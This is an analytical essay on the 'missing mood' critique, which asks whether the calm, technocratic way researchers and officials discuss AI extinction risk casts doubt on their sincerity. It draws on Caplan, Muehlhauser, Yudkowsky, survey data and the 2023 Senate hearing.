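# The "missing mood" critique: whether calm policy language fits the stakes of advanced AI

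## Where the idea of a missing mood comes from and what it can show

A missing mood is an emotion that reasonable people would show if they held a certain view, but that the people who actually hold it do not show. The American economist Bryan Caplan proposed the idea in two blog posts, in December 2015 and January 2016, as a rough way to judge how much to trust people who argue about politics. The idea is now part of the dispute over how to talk about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers, company heads and officials say that AI might kill everyone, but discuss it in the tone of ordinary policy. Critics count that tone against them. Others answer that calm is a professional duty, or that alarm drives away the listeners who matter.

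Suppose a researcher tells a parliamentary committee that AI has a one-in-ten chance of ending human life within thirty years. She then spends twenty minutes on reporting thresholds for large data centres and asks for a modest increase in a testing agency's budget. Her proposals may all be sensible, but a listener may wonder whether she believes her own figure. An engineer who gave a passenger aircraft a one-in-ten chance of crashing would not go on to discuss the seat belts. The underlying question in the dispute is how much the listener can conclude from the researcher's manner.

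An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks*, which contrasts such risks with global disasters that would be horrible but that humanity could eventually recover from, such as a world war fought with conventional weapons. In the case of AI, the worry usually concerns superintelligence and loss of control. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes.

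Technocratic framing means presenting an issue in neutral language, as a matter of standards, tests, trade-offs and managed risk. The researcher before the committee stated an existential risk and then framed it this way. People often do so because of the Overton window, the range of positions they can state in public without being dismissed as extreme. Joe Overton of the Mackinac Center, a think tank, devised the concept in the mid-1990s to explain to donors how an organisation that fights no elections can still influence policy. His colleagues named it after him following his death in 2003, according to the Mackinac Center's *What Is the Overton Window*. The original version concerned policies more than statements. The Mackinac Center compares the full range of possible policies to an upright yardstick, only part of which is politically possible at any one time.

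A speaker's tone doesn't always match the strength of the policy they propose. A diplomat can propose a worldwide halt to AI development in dry treaty language, while a campaigner can plead in tears for a labelling rule. A missing mood is a matter of tone, so complaining about it is different from complaining that the speaker's proposals are too weak, though people often make both complaints together.

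### Mood affiliation and Caplan's reply

Caplan was answering Tyler Cowen, a fellow economist at George Mason University. In *The fallacy of mood affiliation* (2011), on the blog Marginal Revolution, Cowen described people who first choose a mood or attitude, then adopt the views that match it, and finally justify the views by the mood. In debates about economic growth, the mood is often optimism or pessimism, and people derive from it a string of opinions that ought to be independent of one another. One of his examples is the person who has noticed that air and water are getting cleaner and so dismisses well-grounded accounts of particular environmental problems. Another is the person who sees a political war against the poor and so will not consider any analysis that blames the poor for some of their problems.

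A reader on Econlib (2011), an economics site that hosted Caplan's blog, objected that mood affiliation is not a fallacy because it is not an error in reasoning. The economist David Henderson, also on Econlib (2019), thought the idea was sound and important but badly named, because people seldom choose their moods. In his view, most of Cowen's examples show people who have reached a conclusion, perhaps on strong evidence, and then dismiss whatever contradicts it. One of Henderson's readers distinguished mood affiliation, which explains how someone came to hold an opinion, from confirmation bias, which protects an opinion they already have.

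Cowen would advise a listener to distrust views that are connected only by a shared mood. Replying on Econlib in December 2015, Caplan agreed that the wish to feel a certain way leads people into error, but he argued that while some moods are symptoms of error, others are symptoms of accuracy. He thought people were right to give more credence to someone who discusses alleged war crimes sombrely than to someone who is flippant about them. He said he had never bothered to investigate Holocaust denial, in part because the deniers he had met found genocide hilarious.

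His main example came from Alex Epstein's book *The Moral Case for Fossil Fuels*. Epstein argued that if the energy on which civilisation runs turned out to have a tragic flaw, the proper reaction would be sorrow. Caplan expanded this into four moods that a reasonable person would feel on becoming convinced that fossil fuels were a major danger:

- sadness that a crucial resource has terrible side effects;
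- gratitude for what the resource has made possible;
- resignation at having to give up many of those benefits;
- determination to save as many of them as possible with the best substitutes.

Caplan argued that an opponent of fossil fuels who shows none of these moods is probably not being reasonable, and that if nearly all opponents lack them, the movement's central tenets deserve suspicion. In the same post, he cautioned that lacking the moods does not make anyone wrong and called the method a "fallible heuristic". He wrote that anyone with the time and expertise to assess the claims directly should "review the facts and forget the moods".

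Caplan also wrote in the post that people find a speaker more reliable when he is calm than when he is hysterical, and he considered this justified too. That remark fits awkwardly with the use that critics of calm AI talk later made of the post. Both sides of the AI dispute can cite him, defenders of technocratic language for his preference for calm over hysteria and critics for his example of flippant talk about war crimes. The two remarks are consistent, because a speaker can be grave without being agitated, as a judge is when passing sentence for murder. But the AI critique is usually aimed at a flat voice that is neither hysterical nor flippant, and Caplan's examples do not settle what to make of that. One of his readers, M Larsen, saw this difficulty and wrote that he would take someone less seriously if they were calm in telling him his house was on fire.

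### Three political cases

In a second Econlib post in January 2016, Caplan applied the test to positions he rejects. He also published the post on his blog, Bet On It, as *The Missing Moods*.

Caplan's first example was the hawk. He argued that because modern war nearly always kills many innocent people, a reasonable supporter of a war would feel sorrow and constantly yearn for a peaceful way out. He had never met a hawk who expressed this. Instead he saw anger and machismo, and he considered Senator Ted Cruz's quip about finding out whether sand can glow in the dark typical. His second example was the immigration restrictionist, who ought to feel anguish that a great opportunity to end poverty must go to waste, and pity for people shut out because of where their parents live. Caplan had met a couple of restrictionists who expressed these feelings in private and had read a few who did so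 in public, but he found anger and xenophobia far more common.

For supporters of labour market regulation, the missing mood is surprise. Forcing employers to treat workers better makes hiring less attractive, so economists would expect some loss of jobs. Caplan argued that supporters who cite studies finding little or no loss should be struck by their luck and worried that they had missed some long-term damage. They do not sound struck or worried. This is the most useful of his three cases, since surprise follows evidence more closely than sorrow does. Someone who shows no curiosity when a finding defies the usual expectation and matches his hopes exactly may have stopped checking. But the case persuades only a listener who already shares Caplan's view of what the usual expectation is.

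Caplan, who is a pacifist and a libertarian, then turned to his own side. He admitted that many avowed pacifists sympathise with evil regimes they do not want to fight, and said he had often heard libertarians sneer at the poor in private. He called these good reasons for outsiders to distrust both groups, but he did not name any mood missing in himself.

Caplan's claim had also become stronger since December. He had first written that a missing mood should make a listener suspicious, but he now wrote that the hawks' missing mood was "a strong reason to think" their view false. He reasoned that a fitting mood suggests that the speaker is credible, and that credibility suggests that the view is true. The evidence weakens at each step, because many careless people hold true beliefs, and a hawk who laughs at civilian deaths may still be right about a particular war.

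Caplan thought his hawks sincerely wanted the war but were bad judges of it. When Luke Muehlhauser (2021) applied the phrase to AI researchers in *Musk's non-missing mood*, the charge became that people may not really believe what they profess. The two charges require different evidence and support different conclusions. If a speaker's carelessness lowers a listener's confidence in a claim, then the calm of those who warn about AI is a reason to worry less about AI. Most critics of that calm want people to worry more. They already accept the danger on other grounds and treat the tone as a fault in the speaker. They are entitled to do so, but only because of those other grounds, since a missing mood is not evidence that AI is dangerous.

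### The inference in numbers

How strongly calm supports a charge of insincerity depends on how much more common calm is among people who do not mean what they profess than among people who do. Statisticians call the ratio of these two frequencies a likelihood ratio. Multiplying the prior odds that someone is insincere by this ratio gives the updated odds.

Suppose 200 people all say that AI may well cause human extinction, and half of them are sincere. Suppose also that 60% of the sincere people appear calm, because temperaments differ and people get used to bad news, and that 90% of the insincere people appear calm. Then 150 people appear calm, and 60 of them, or 40%, are sincere. The likelihood ratio is 60% to 90%, or two thirds, so seeing that a speaker is calm lowers the probability that he is sincere from 50% to 40%.

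Suppose the same 200 people worked in a profession that discourages displays of feeling, so that 95% of the sincere and 98% of the insincere appeared calm. The ratio would rise to about 0.97, and the probability of sincerity would fall only to about 49%. Calm would be almost worthless as evidence, although the sincere people would be as frightened as before.

| | Sincere who appear calm | Insincere who appear calm | Chance of sincerity if calm | Chance of sincerity if visibly distressed |
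|---|---|---|---|---|
| No strong norm | 60% | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| Strong professional norm | 95% | 98% | 49% | 71% |

The percentages are invented, but some of the conclusions don't depend on the exact values. If calm lowers the probability that a speaker is sincere, visible distress must raise it, so a critic who hears calm as insincerity and alarm as hysteria, and counts both against the speaker's sincerity, is making a mathematical error. In this example, distress raises the probability by more than calm lowers it. Without the norm, 40 sincere people and 10 insincere ones show distress, so a distressed speaker has an 80% probability of being sincere. Under the norm, the probability is still 71%, but only 7 of the 200 people show distress, so listeners can rarely use this evidence.

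Caplan's step from the individual to the movement is weaker than it looks, for a related reason. Suppose a group's ten calm members are either all sincere or all insincere. If each one's manner were independent evidence, the listener would multiply the odds of sincerity by two thirds ten times, and the probability would drop from 50% to under 2%. Under the strong norm, it would drop only to about 42%. Members of one profession also copy one another's manner, so ten calm colleagues may be little more evidence than one, and their calm may reflect the etiquette of their field.

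How much we can infer from calm therefore depends heavily on the setting. Strong norms govern committee testimony, journal articles and regulators' reports, so calm in them is almost uninformative. Talk among friends is better evidence because the norms are weaker. Sacrifices, such as leaving a well-paid job or changing one's field of research, may be better still, since etiquette rarely forbids them.

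Nobody in this discussion had measured the frequencies. Caplan ended his December post by asking for the best psychological research on the correlation between mood and accuracy. A reader suggested "depressive realism", the idea that depressed people judge some things more accurately, but added that they recognize when they have no control and also think they have none when they do. If that is right, their gloom is a consistent bias that is sometimes correct by coincidence.

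### Three kinds of calm speaker

The calculation assumed that everyone in the group professed the belief. Many people who speak calmly about AI do not.

The test was made for speakers who say they believe extinction is a real possibility. Their manner can be compared with their words.

A speaker who rejects the belief isn't missing a mood. If he thinks superintelligence is centuries away, or that engineers will easily keep it under control, his calm fits his view. Telling him that he ought to be frightened assumes the point in dispute. Adam Casey, a reader of Caplan's January post on Econlib, raised the general form of this objection. He argued that nobody endorses a policy he thinks does terrible harm, so it is no surprise that its supporters show no grief over that harm. He applied this to Caplan, who favours open borders. A supporter of open borders ought to be very nervous about the collapse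 of Western civilisation, but Caplan is not, because he does not believe that the policy seriously risks it. To persuade someone who thinks superintelligence is distant or easy to control, a critic has to argue about the technology.

The remaining case is an official who privately holds the belief but thinks it a duty not to frighten people. She may be as worried as any campaigner, but she would speak calmly in any emergency, because she expects panic to do harm or because her office requires it. Her calm reflects that policy rather than how worried she is. Readers of the January post described similar cases among Caplan's hawks. Joseph Hertzlinger suggested that hawks hide their sympathy for foreign civilians on purpose, so that an enemy gains nothing by putting its own people in harm's way. Another reader, Phil, concluded more broadly that public figures choose the moods they show for strategic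 reasons, so those moods are often more noise than signal.

Critics can still object that the public may have a right to know how worried the official is, or that her calm may lead others to underrate the danger. These objections concern her judgement about what to disclose and how, and they would apply even if everyone agreed that she was sincere.

A listener often cannot tell why a speaker sounds calm. A minister who speaks only of standards and investment may disbelieve the warnings, may believe them but think it wrong to say so, or may have endorsed them last year and not thought about them since. The listener will usually learn more by asking him what probability he puts on catastrophe than by judging his demeanor.

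### Objections to the test itself

Even when someone professes the belief, applying the test requires predicting what a sincere believer would feel, and people may not be good at that. A reader called mk, commenting on the December post on Econlib, doubted that a hundred people picked at random would agree on the right mixture of emotions for a given belief, and added that any answer they did agree on would probably reflect the status quo. Readers' disagreement over the fossil-fuel example supports his doubt. Dan Miller thought sadness, resignation and determination were quite common among environmentalists, but found it bizarre to expect gratitude. ThomasH thought gratitude for past benefits was irrelevant to a decision about future emissions. M Larsen argued that after decades of knowing about the danger, a reasonable person would have got past sorrow and might well have reached frustration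 or outrage.

Larsen's point applies fairly strongly to AI. A researcher who first took the risk seriously ten years ago has had ten years to get used to it, so her calm today is weak evidence of how she felt then. Calm can even be evidence of sincerity. If 80% of sincere people appear calm but only 70% of insincere people do, because some of them feign alarm to attract attention, then calm raises the probability of sincerity from 50% to about 53%. A listener who does not know which set of figures is closer to the truth cannot tell whether calm should raise or lower that probability.

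Differences in values cause a second difficulty. Jeff, a reader of the January post, said that world poverty did not bother him very much and that he thought this normal, because people care most about those close to them and grow numb to common suffering. If he opposes immigration without anguish, his mood accurately reflects that he weighs foreigners' interests differently from Caplan. He also noticed that Caplan's own posts on open borders are seldom anguished, although by Caplan's account billions of people suffer under the present rules every day. This example seriously weakens the heuristic, because Caplan invented it and fails his own test on the subject he cares about most, yet nobody doubts his sincerity.

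A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Musk's non-missing mood* attributed the mistake to the critic treating half of his own position as so obvious that no reasonable person could dispute it. The critic then needs some other explanation for people who act as if they dispute it. The commenter advised readers to "beware of starting with disagreement and concluding insincerity". This warning applies less to someone who has put the chance of extinction at one in ten, since she has already accepted that half of the critic's position. But she may still care less than the critic does about distant generations, or think worry is pointless where she can do nothing.

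This makes it easy to object that the test is a weapon. Vladimir, another reader in January, called it "a dishonest debating tactic that can be turned against anyone". He asked whether a reasonable anti-communist must speak in sorrow and anguish because the world has to give up the hope of perfect equality. In a comment on the December post, a reader had already rewritten the four moods with chattel slavery in place of fossil fuels, so that abolitionists owed slavery some gratitude. Others answered that slavery was evil in itself, while fossil fuels are bad only for their effects. That answer defends the fossil-fuel case, but it implies that one must settle the moral question before knowing which mood is missing.

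An accusation about tone is also easy to make and hard to refute. It requires no knowledge of the subject, and any feeling the accused shows afterward looks staged. A listener who starts from the mood will find something missing in nearly every opponent, so one partial remedy is to start from a specific doubt about the argument, such as that its author has ignored the people who will be harmed. The listener can then use the missing mood as a clue to where the gap lies.

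The test holds up best against these objections when people apply it to themselves. Most of the facts that an outside observer lacks are easier for the person herself to see, such as her usual temperament, whether her job requires her to sound composed, and roughly what she values. For example, an activist campaigning for more openness in an organisation may notice that she feels no regret about the time it will take or the other projects it will displace. That gives her reason to ask whether she ever considered those losses. She may keep her view, or she may find that her opponents had weighed something she had not.

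In *Reflections on My Own Missing Mood*, a self-described optimist about AI examines his own calm about the risk of extinction. Out of humility, he accepts a 25% probability of doom for the sake of discussion, but his own estimate is much lower. His feelings follow his own estimate, since he cannot make himself feel that the world is doomed when he does not think it is. He adds that he would probably stay calm even if an unstoppable asteroid were on its way. An outsider who heard him calmly say "25%" might have suspected him of bad faith, but he found that his mood had always matched the number he believed rather than the one he used in debate.

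## The argument applied to AI researchers, 2017 to 2022

### How calm spreads

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley studied how people react to a possible emergency when others are present. Participants filled in questionnaires in a waiting room while smoke came in through a vent in the wall. Some were alone. Others sat with two people who were secretly working for the experimenters. Macmillan's social psychology textbook describes how these two looked up briefly at the smoke and went back to their forms. The rest sat in groups of three, none of whom knew the smoke was staged.

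Of the people who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. Only 10% of those sitting with the confederates did, according to *Bystander Apathy*, an essay on LessWrong, the main forum of the rationalist community, whose members try to correct their own biases. Someone reported the smoke in only three of the eight groups of three. In the other five, nobody did, even after smoke had filled the room, according to a textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico.

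If three people each had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke and decided independently, at least one would report it about 98% of the time. The actual groups reported it 38% of the time, roughly what one would expect if each member's chance had fallen to 15%. Ordinary strangers therefore held each other back almost as much as the confederates did. With only eight groups the exact rate is uncertain, but the gap between 38% and 98% is too wide for chance to explain.

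Psychologists usually give two reasons for the bystander effect. One is diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone hopes someone else will take the trouble to act. The other is pluralistic ignorance, in which people hide their unease while they look around for cues, see calm faces, and conclude nobody else is worried. FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, a chapter in an open-science textbook, uses the term "social inhibition" for the delay that passive companions cause.

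If pluralistic ignorance also affects AI researchers, it helps explain why they copy one another's manner. It also gives critics a reason to object to calm without accusing anyone of insincerity, because people who hide their worry make it harder for others to show theirs.

### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied the experiment to AI in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of mental tasks that people can.

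Yudkowsky began by arguing that a fire alarm creates common knowledge. Everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody loses face by walking out. Most people would say that an alarm provides evidence of a fire, but he thought smoke under a door was better evidence, and he could not remember an alarm that had involved an actual fire. He concluded that people who hesitate at the sight of smoke are mostly afraid of looking foolish, even if they believe they are weighing the odds of a fire.

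Yudkowsky argued that AGI will have no such alarm because people will be able to explain away every sign of it. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, he took it as evidence that existing methods were more general than he had thought, but others could answer that Go had been easier than expected. Prominent researchers had written that AGI was not near because they did not know how to build it, their daily work was still hard, and their systems still lacked common sense. He replied that all of this would probably remain true until very near the end. Even the inventors of a technology can misjudge how close it is. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and the two of them achieved it two years later.

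Yudkowsky also described a conference panel at which most of the well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, much more tentatively. He inferred that their earlier confidence came from wanting to damp down hype and that they had no real forecast behind it. This is a single case told by one side, but his method was sound because he asked for a specific prediction and so did not have to guess at anyone's feelings.

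Yudkowsky also cited Caplan's missing mood, four years before Muehlhauser did. His example, taken from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, was a fleet of aliens due to land in thirty years. He said that someone who casually remarks that nothing can be done yet is missing a mood, because having no idea how to prepare ought to alarm them. He would also expect them to have a schedule for what to start and when. This version of the critique applies even to people who think AGI is decades away, if they accept that it will be dangerous.

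MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* quoted the essay's conclusion that people can act without a clear signal or wait until it is too late to help much. Several readers were unconvinced. Sarah, who thought AI was further off than Yudkowsky did, questioned whether anyone ever ought to feel a certain way. Another pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them from childhood, so training might matter more than the clarity of the signal. A third noted that we build fire alarms because fires are common, and that the space industry has no alarm for alien invasions.

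The analogy also has a limit that favours the sceptics. Latané and Darley had staged the smoke, so the participants who sat still were in no danger. Their experiment is good evidence that other people's calm is a poor reason to feel safe, but it is not evidence about whether a given advance in AI is a sign of danger.

### The same reading of COVID-19

In late February 2020, the blogger Falkovich (2020) applied the smoke experiment to the new coronavirus in *Seeing the Smoke*. He complained that American media were telling people to worry more about seasonal flu, that officials seemed unaware of the problem, and that Vox had mocked people in Silicon Valley for taking precautions. He thought most people would rather fall ill than be seen preparing before it was socially acceptable. He had sold a tenth of his shares on 17 February and stocked a month of supplies, and he gave his readers permission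 to prepare too. One reader called the epidemic partly a rehearsal for an existential risk, since people might one day face a similar one-in-five chance of disaster from AI.

Falkovich was right about the pandemic, and the American stock market later fell 32% from its February peak. His claim to have seen it early is weaker. A reviewer who later went through that month's *New York Times* coverage found that the post roughly matched the paper's coverage the week it appeared. Another reader had asked at the time how this outbreak compared with SARS, swine flu and avian flu, which was a good question because one correct alarm does not show how often such alarms are correct.

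### Muehlhauser's two tests

Muehlhauser worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funded research on AI risk. In his July 2021 post, he wrote that he and his colleagues had spoken over the years to many machine learning researchers who put the chance that AI would destroy civilisation within a few decades at 5%, 15% or even 40%. Many of these researchers did not seem to be upset, worried or sad, or to be doing anything in particular about it.

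Muehlhauser contrasted them with Elon Musk, who he thought felt the danger "in his bones". When the podcaster Joe Rogan asked about his warnings, Musk stared at the table, took a deep breath and said that he had tried for years to get people to slow AI down or regulate it, but nobody had listened. He said he had raised the danger with President Obama, with Congress and at a meeting of the governors of all fifty states. Regulation normally comes only after a technology has caused harm and a public outcry, followed by years of investigation and rule-making, and Musk thought that would be too late for AI. Muehlhauser believed Musk's claim that he had founded Neuralink, which develops brain-computer implants, to avert an AI catastrophe. He doubted that the implants would do this, but he was grateful that Musk was trying.

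Muehlhauser was reporting an impression. He did not say how many researchers there were or what they did in the following months. Some had named a figure only after discussion and argument, so a few may have been conceding a point to a persistent visitor. The comparison with Musk is also uneven, because he was speaking to a huge audience about a campaign he had already lost, while the researchers were talking to colleagues or a possible funder.

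The post contains two tests, one of displayed emotion and one of changed behaviour. Behaviour is usually the better evidence, because changing it is harder than looking sad. But people act on a belief only if they also care about the outcome and can see something useful to do, so someone who does nothing may still be sincere.

The size of the estimate matters too. Spread evenly over thirty years, a 5% chance of catastrophe is a risk of about 1 in 600 a year, while a 40% chance is about 1 in 60. A reader called Kaelthas compared the danger to that of getting cancer in the next few decades, which people live with calmly. He thought most people who say they care about the fate of mankind do not. If he is right, the researchers may believe their numbers but regard the catastrophe mainly as a threat to themselves. Researchers who put the risk at 5% would then have no missing mood. The explanation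 is much less convincing for those who put it at 40%, since few people would stay calm about a 40% chance of their own early death.

### Replies about emotion

Some of Muehlhauser's readers thought he was praising a harmful habit. One of them cited an earlier essay by Nate Soares of MIRI about people who try to keep an internal "grim-o-meter" in line with the state of the world. Soares compared them to a film detective who grows grimmer as a kidnapped child comes into greater danger. He argued that this cannot work for real global problems. A person has perhaps seven or twelve degrees of grimness, and anyone who honestly matched theirs to the state of the world would stay at the maximum for life. He advised people to be grim when the task in front of them requires it and to rest, play and be curious otherwise, which he thought was compatible with a firm resolve to change the world.

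The reader who cited him added that people who are constantly weighed down do not do creative research, and that they burn out more often. He expected anyone working on AI risk to panic now and then, as he did, but he did not want showing panic to become a requirement for researchers.

Soares's advice is a good answer to the test of emotion, because if the most committed people follow it, they will often be cheerful, and their cheerfulness will not count against them. It does not defend researchers who also fail the test of behaviour, because Soares recommended calm as a way of getting the work done. Muehlhauser complained that he saw no sign of distress at all, and he did not ask for constant gloom.

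Other readers thought the distress had already passed. A commenter named Robert suggested that everyone has a fairly fixed level of anxiety, which bad news raises for a few weeks or months at most, even when the news is a death sentence. He gave himself as an example. He thought AI would very probably kill his young children, and for a time he harangued everyone he knew. His acquaintances ignored him and his wife grew angry at his negativity, so he stopped talking about it and settled into what he called "hedonistic fatalism". Anyone who met him afterwards would have seen a calm man doing nothing about AI, so he would have failed both of Muehlhauser's tests, even though his view was bleaker than that of any researcher in the post.

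### Replies about action

Robert gave up because he saw nothing he could do, and one reader suspected the same was true of the researchers. On this account, people are upset when they first become convinced of the danger, look for something useful to do, find nothing, and build psychological defences so they can carry on.

Another reader answered that this excuse works badly for people who do AI research for a living. They can quit and so stop adding to the problem, move to safety research, or help make the danger widely known so that everyone can stop together. The objection is strong, because these options are more open to a machine learning researcher than to most people. The first reader granted the point but expected people to go on doing what they enjoy and are good at. Many smokers sincerely believe that cigarettes kill, yet they keep smoking. A researcher who stays in his job may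 likewise believe in the danger but lack the will to leave.

Musk, by contrast, passed both tests but may still have made matters worse. Distress and sacrifice are fair evidence that someone is sincere, but they are poor evidence that he has chosen well. One reader pointed out that one of Musk's main responses to the danger had been to help found OpenAI, which went on to advance the capabilities of language models while many of its original safety staff left. The reader thought this decision had looked doubtful even at the time, because each new organisation makes coordination harder. Another reader had heard OpenAI's Sam Altman suggest that Musk wanted some of its best scientists for Tesla, so Musk's departure from OpenAI may have had little to do with AI risk.

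One reader applied the critique to the people who warn about AI. If they are so worried, he argued, they should show at least a little eager curiosity when someone proposes a new way to make AI safe. He had almost never seen this. They usually became defensive, changed the subject, or raised a problem in a tone that sounded reproachful. He concluded that many of them, at some level, do not want a solution, because too much of their identity depends on the problem being hard.

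His observation may well be accurate, but a simpler explanation is that people who have watched many proposals fail expect the next one to fail too, much as a mathematician does not get excited when a stranger sends in a proof of a famous conjecture. The researchers Muehlhauser discusses deserve the same charity. Both critics start with a firm view of how the other side should feel, and the LessWrong commenter's warning about inferring insincerity from disagreement applies to both.

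### How many researchers profess the belief

Muehlhauser noted that estimates like those he had heard were not rare among researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences. The best evidence on this comes from surveys by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. Katja Grace, the surveys' lead researcher, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she surveyed the field in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

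In the 2023 round, 2,778 researchers responded, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that, depending on the question's wording, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents put at least a 10% chance on an outcome as bad as extinction.

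AI Impacts ran the latest round of its survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. The fullest press account is Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), which is in Hungarian. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed people invited by mistake.

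| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 10% |
| Mean probability | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Share giving at least 10% | 38% to 51%, depending on the wording | 51%, all wordings combined |
| Share giving at least 25% | – | 26% |

About half of those who answered in 2024 therefore profess a belief of the kind Muehlhauser described, and a quarter profess a strong version of it. It is less clear that respondents had become more worried since 2023. The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median that much.

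The figures have other weaknesses. Nine in ten of the people invited did not reply, and those who did may have been more interested in the subject than the rest. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues used to select it. Answers also depend heavily on who is asked. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard on AI risk put a similar question to their audience, the mean answer before the event was 50.5%. The 10% covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, but it does not cover other serious harms. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage.

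Respondents also may not hold their numbers firmly. In 2024 they gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked instead when every occupation could be automated, the answer was 2098. Yudkowsky had noticed a similar gap in the 2016 survey, where the answers were 44 years for tasks and 121 for occupations, and took it as a sign that people had no means of making the estimates they gave. One of his readers offered a milder explanation. The people asked about all occupations had first dated several individual ones, and may have pushed each harder case further into the future to stay consistent. Portfolio reports that the survey team still does not know why the gap is so large.

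On either explanation, the answers depend heavily on how AI Impacts asks. Some researchers who wrote 10% may have worked out that figure years ago, and others may have thought of it on the spot and soon forgotten it. A researcher in the second group would look calm and change nothing about his life. His answer would be sincere, but he wouldn't hold the belief in the way Muehlhauser's test requires. A critic who wants him to act would first have to persuade him to take his own number seriously.

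Asking researchers about policy comes a little closer to the test of behaviour. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a newer survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Researchers can support a slowdown on a questionnaire without giving anything up, but doing so commits them to a view about what their own field should do.

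## How governments spoke after the extinction warnings of 2023

Until 2023, critics of calm language mostly had in mind researchers who believed AI could cause human extinction. Two public warnings that spring brought this belief to senators, commissioners and prime ministers. Most of them had not reached it on their own, and they had to decide how much of it to repeat.

### The two warnings

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. It asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at launch, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of the AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture. The total later reached 31,810, according to the institute's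 *FLI Open Letters*.

The letter included alarmed questions. In their review of the academic literature on AI and extinction, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) quote two of them: whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization".

The second warning, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, came on 30 May. Its single sentence reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, The New York Times reported in *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent scientists. US Representative Ted Lieu also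 signed.

The Center for AI Safety said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. It wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts took those risks seriously. In effect, it was using signatures as the fire alarm that Yudkowsky had thought AI would never have.

The statement's language is nevertheless a good example of technocratic framing. "Mitigating", "priority" and "societal-scale risks" (its term for risks such as pandemics and nuclear war) are words from a planning document, and only "extinction" is out of place. The center's own publicity used stronger language. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", whereas the signatories had agreed only that the two belong on the same list of priorities. The statement also contained no specific demand, which made it easy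 to sign and easy for a politician to quote. The pause letter did contain one, and anyone who repeated it approvingly would have had to say whether they supported a pause.

### A senator asks about jobs

Two weeks before the statement appeared, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified under oath to a US Senate subcommittee. According to the transcript, the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the chair, Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's own description of superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", said this was his own biggest nightmare, and asked what Altman's was.

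Altman said he expected a significant effect on jobs that was hard to predict, described GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature", and said he was very optimistic about the jobs of the future. Christina Montgomery of IBM also talked about jobs and her company's training courses. The psychologist Gary Marcus, the third witness, then said he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never said what was. Blumenthal invited Altman to reply. Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways, and that if the technology went wrong it could go "quite wrong".

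The critique doesn't apply to Blumenthal, who had not professed any belief about extinction. The sentence was so far outside what senators normally discuss that he looked for an ordinary meaning, and unemployment was the nearest one. Altman is a harder case. He had written the sentence, and when Blumenthal misread it in front of him, he let the misreading stand until another witness objected. Even then he did not mention extinction. Two weeks later, he and hundreds of others signed a statement that used the word.

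One explanation is that he didn't mean it. Another, given by the Center for AI Safety, is that the word is hard to say alone. He may also have thought it unwise for the head of a company to tell Congress that his product's successors could kill everyone. We can't tell from his tone which explanation is right. The answer itself is easier to fault, because it left the subcommittee with a false idea of what he had written.

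Altman suggested that the government license AI models above a certain level of capability, and Senator Richard Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with the Senate to regulate them. A listener would have concluded from Altman's requests alone that something serious was happening.

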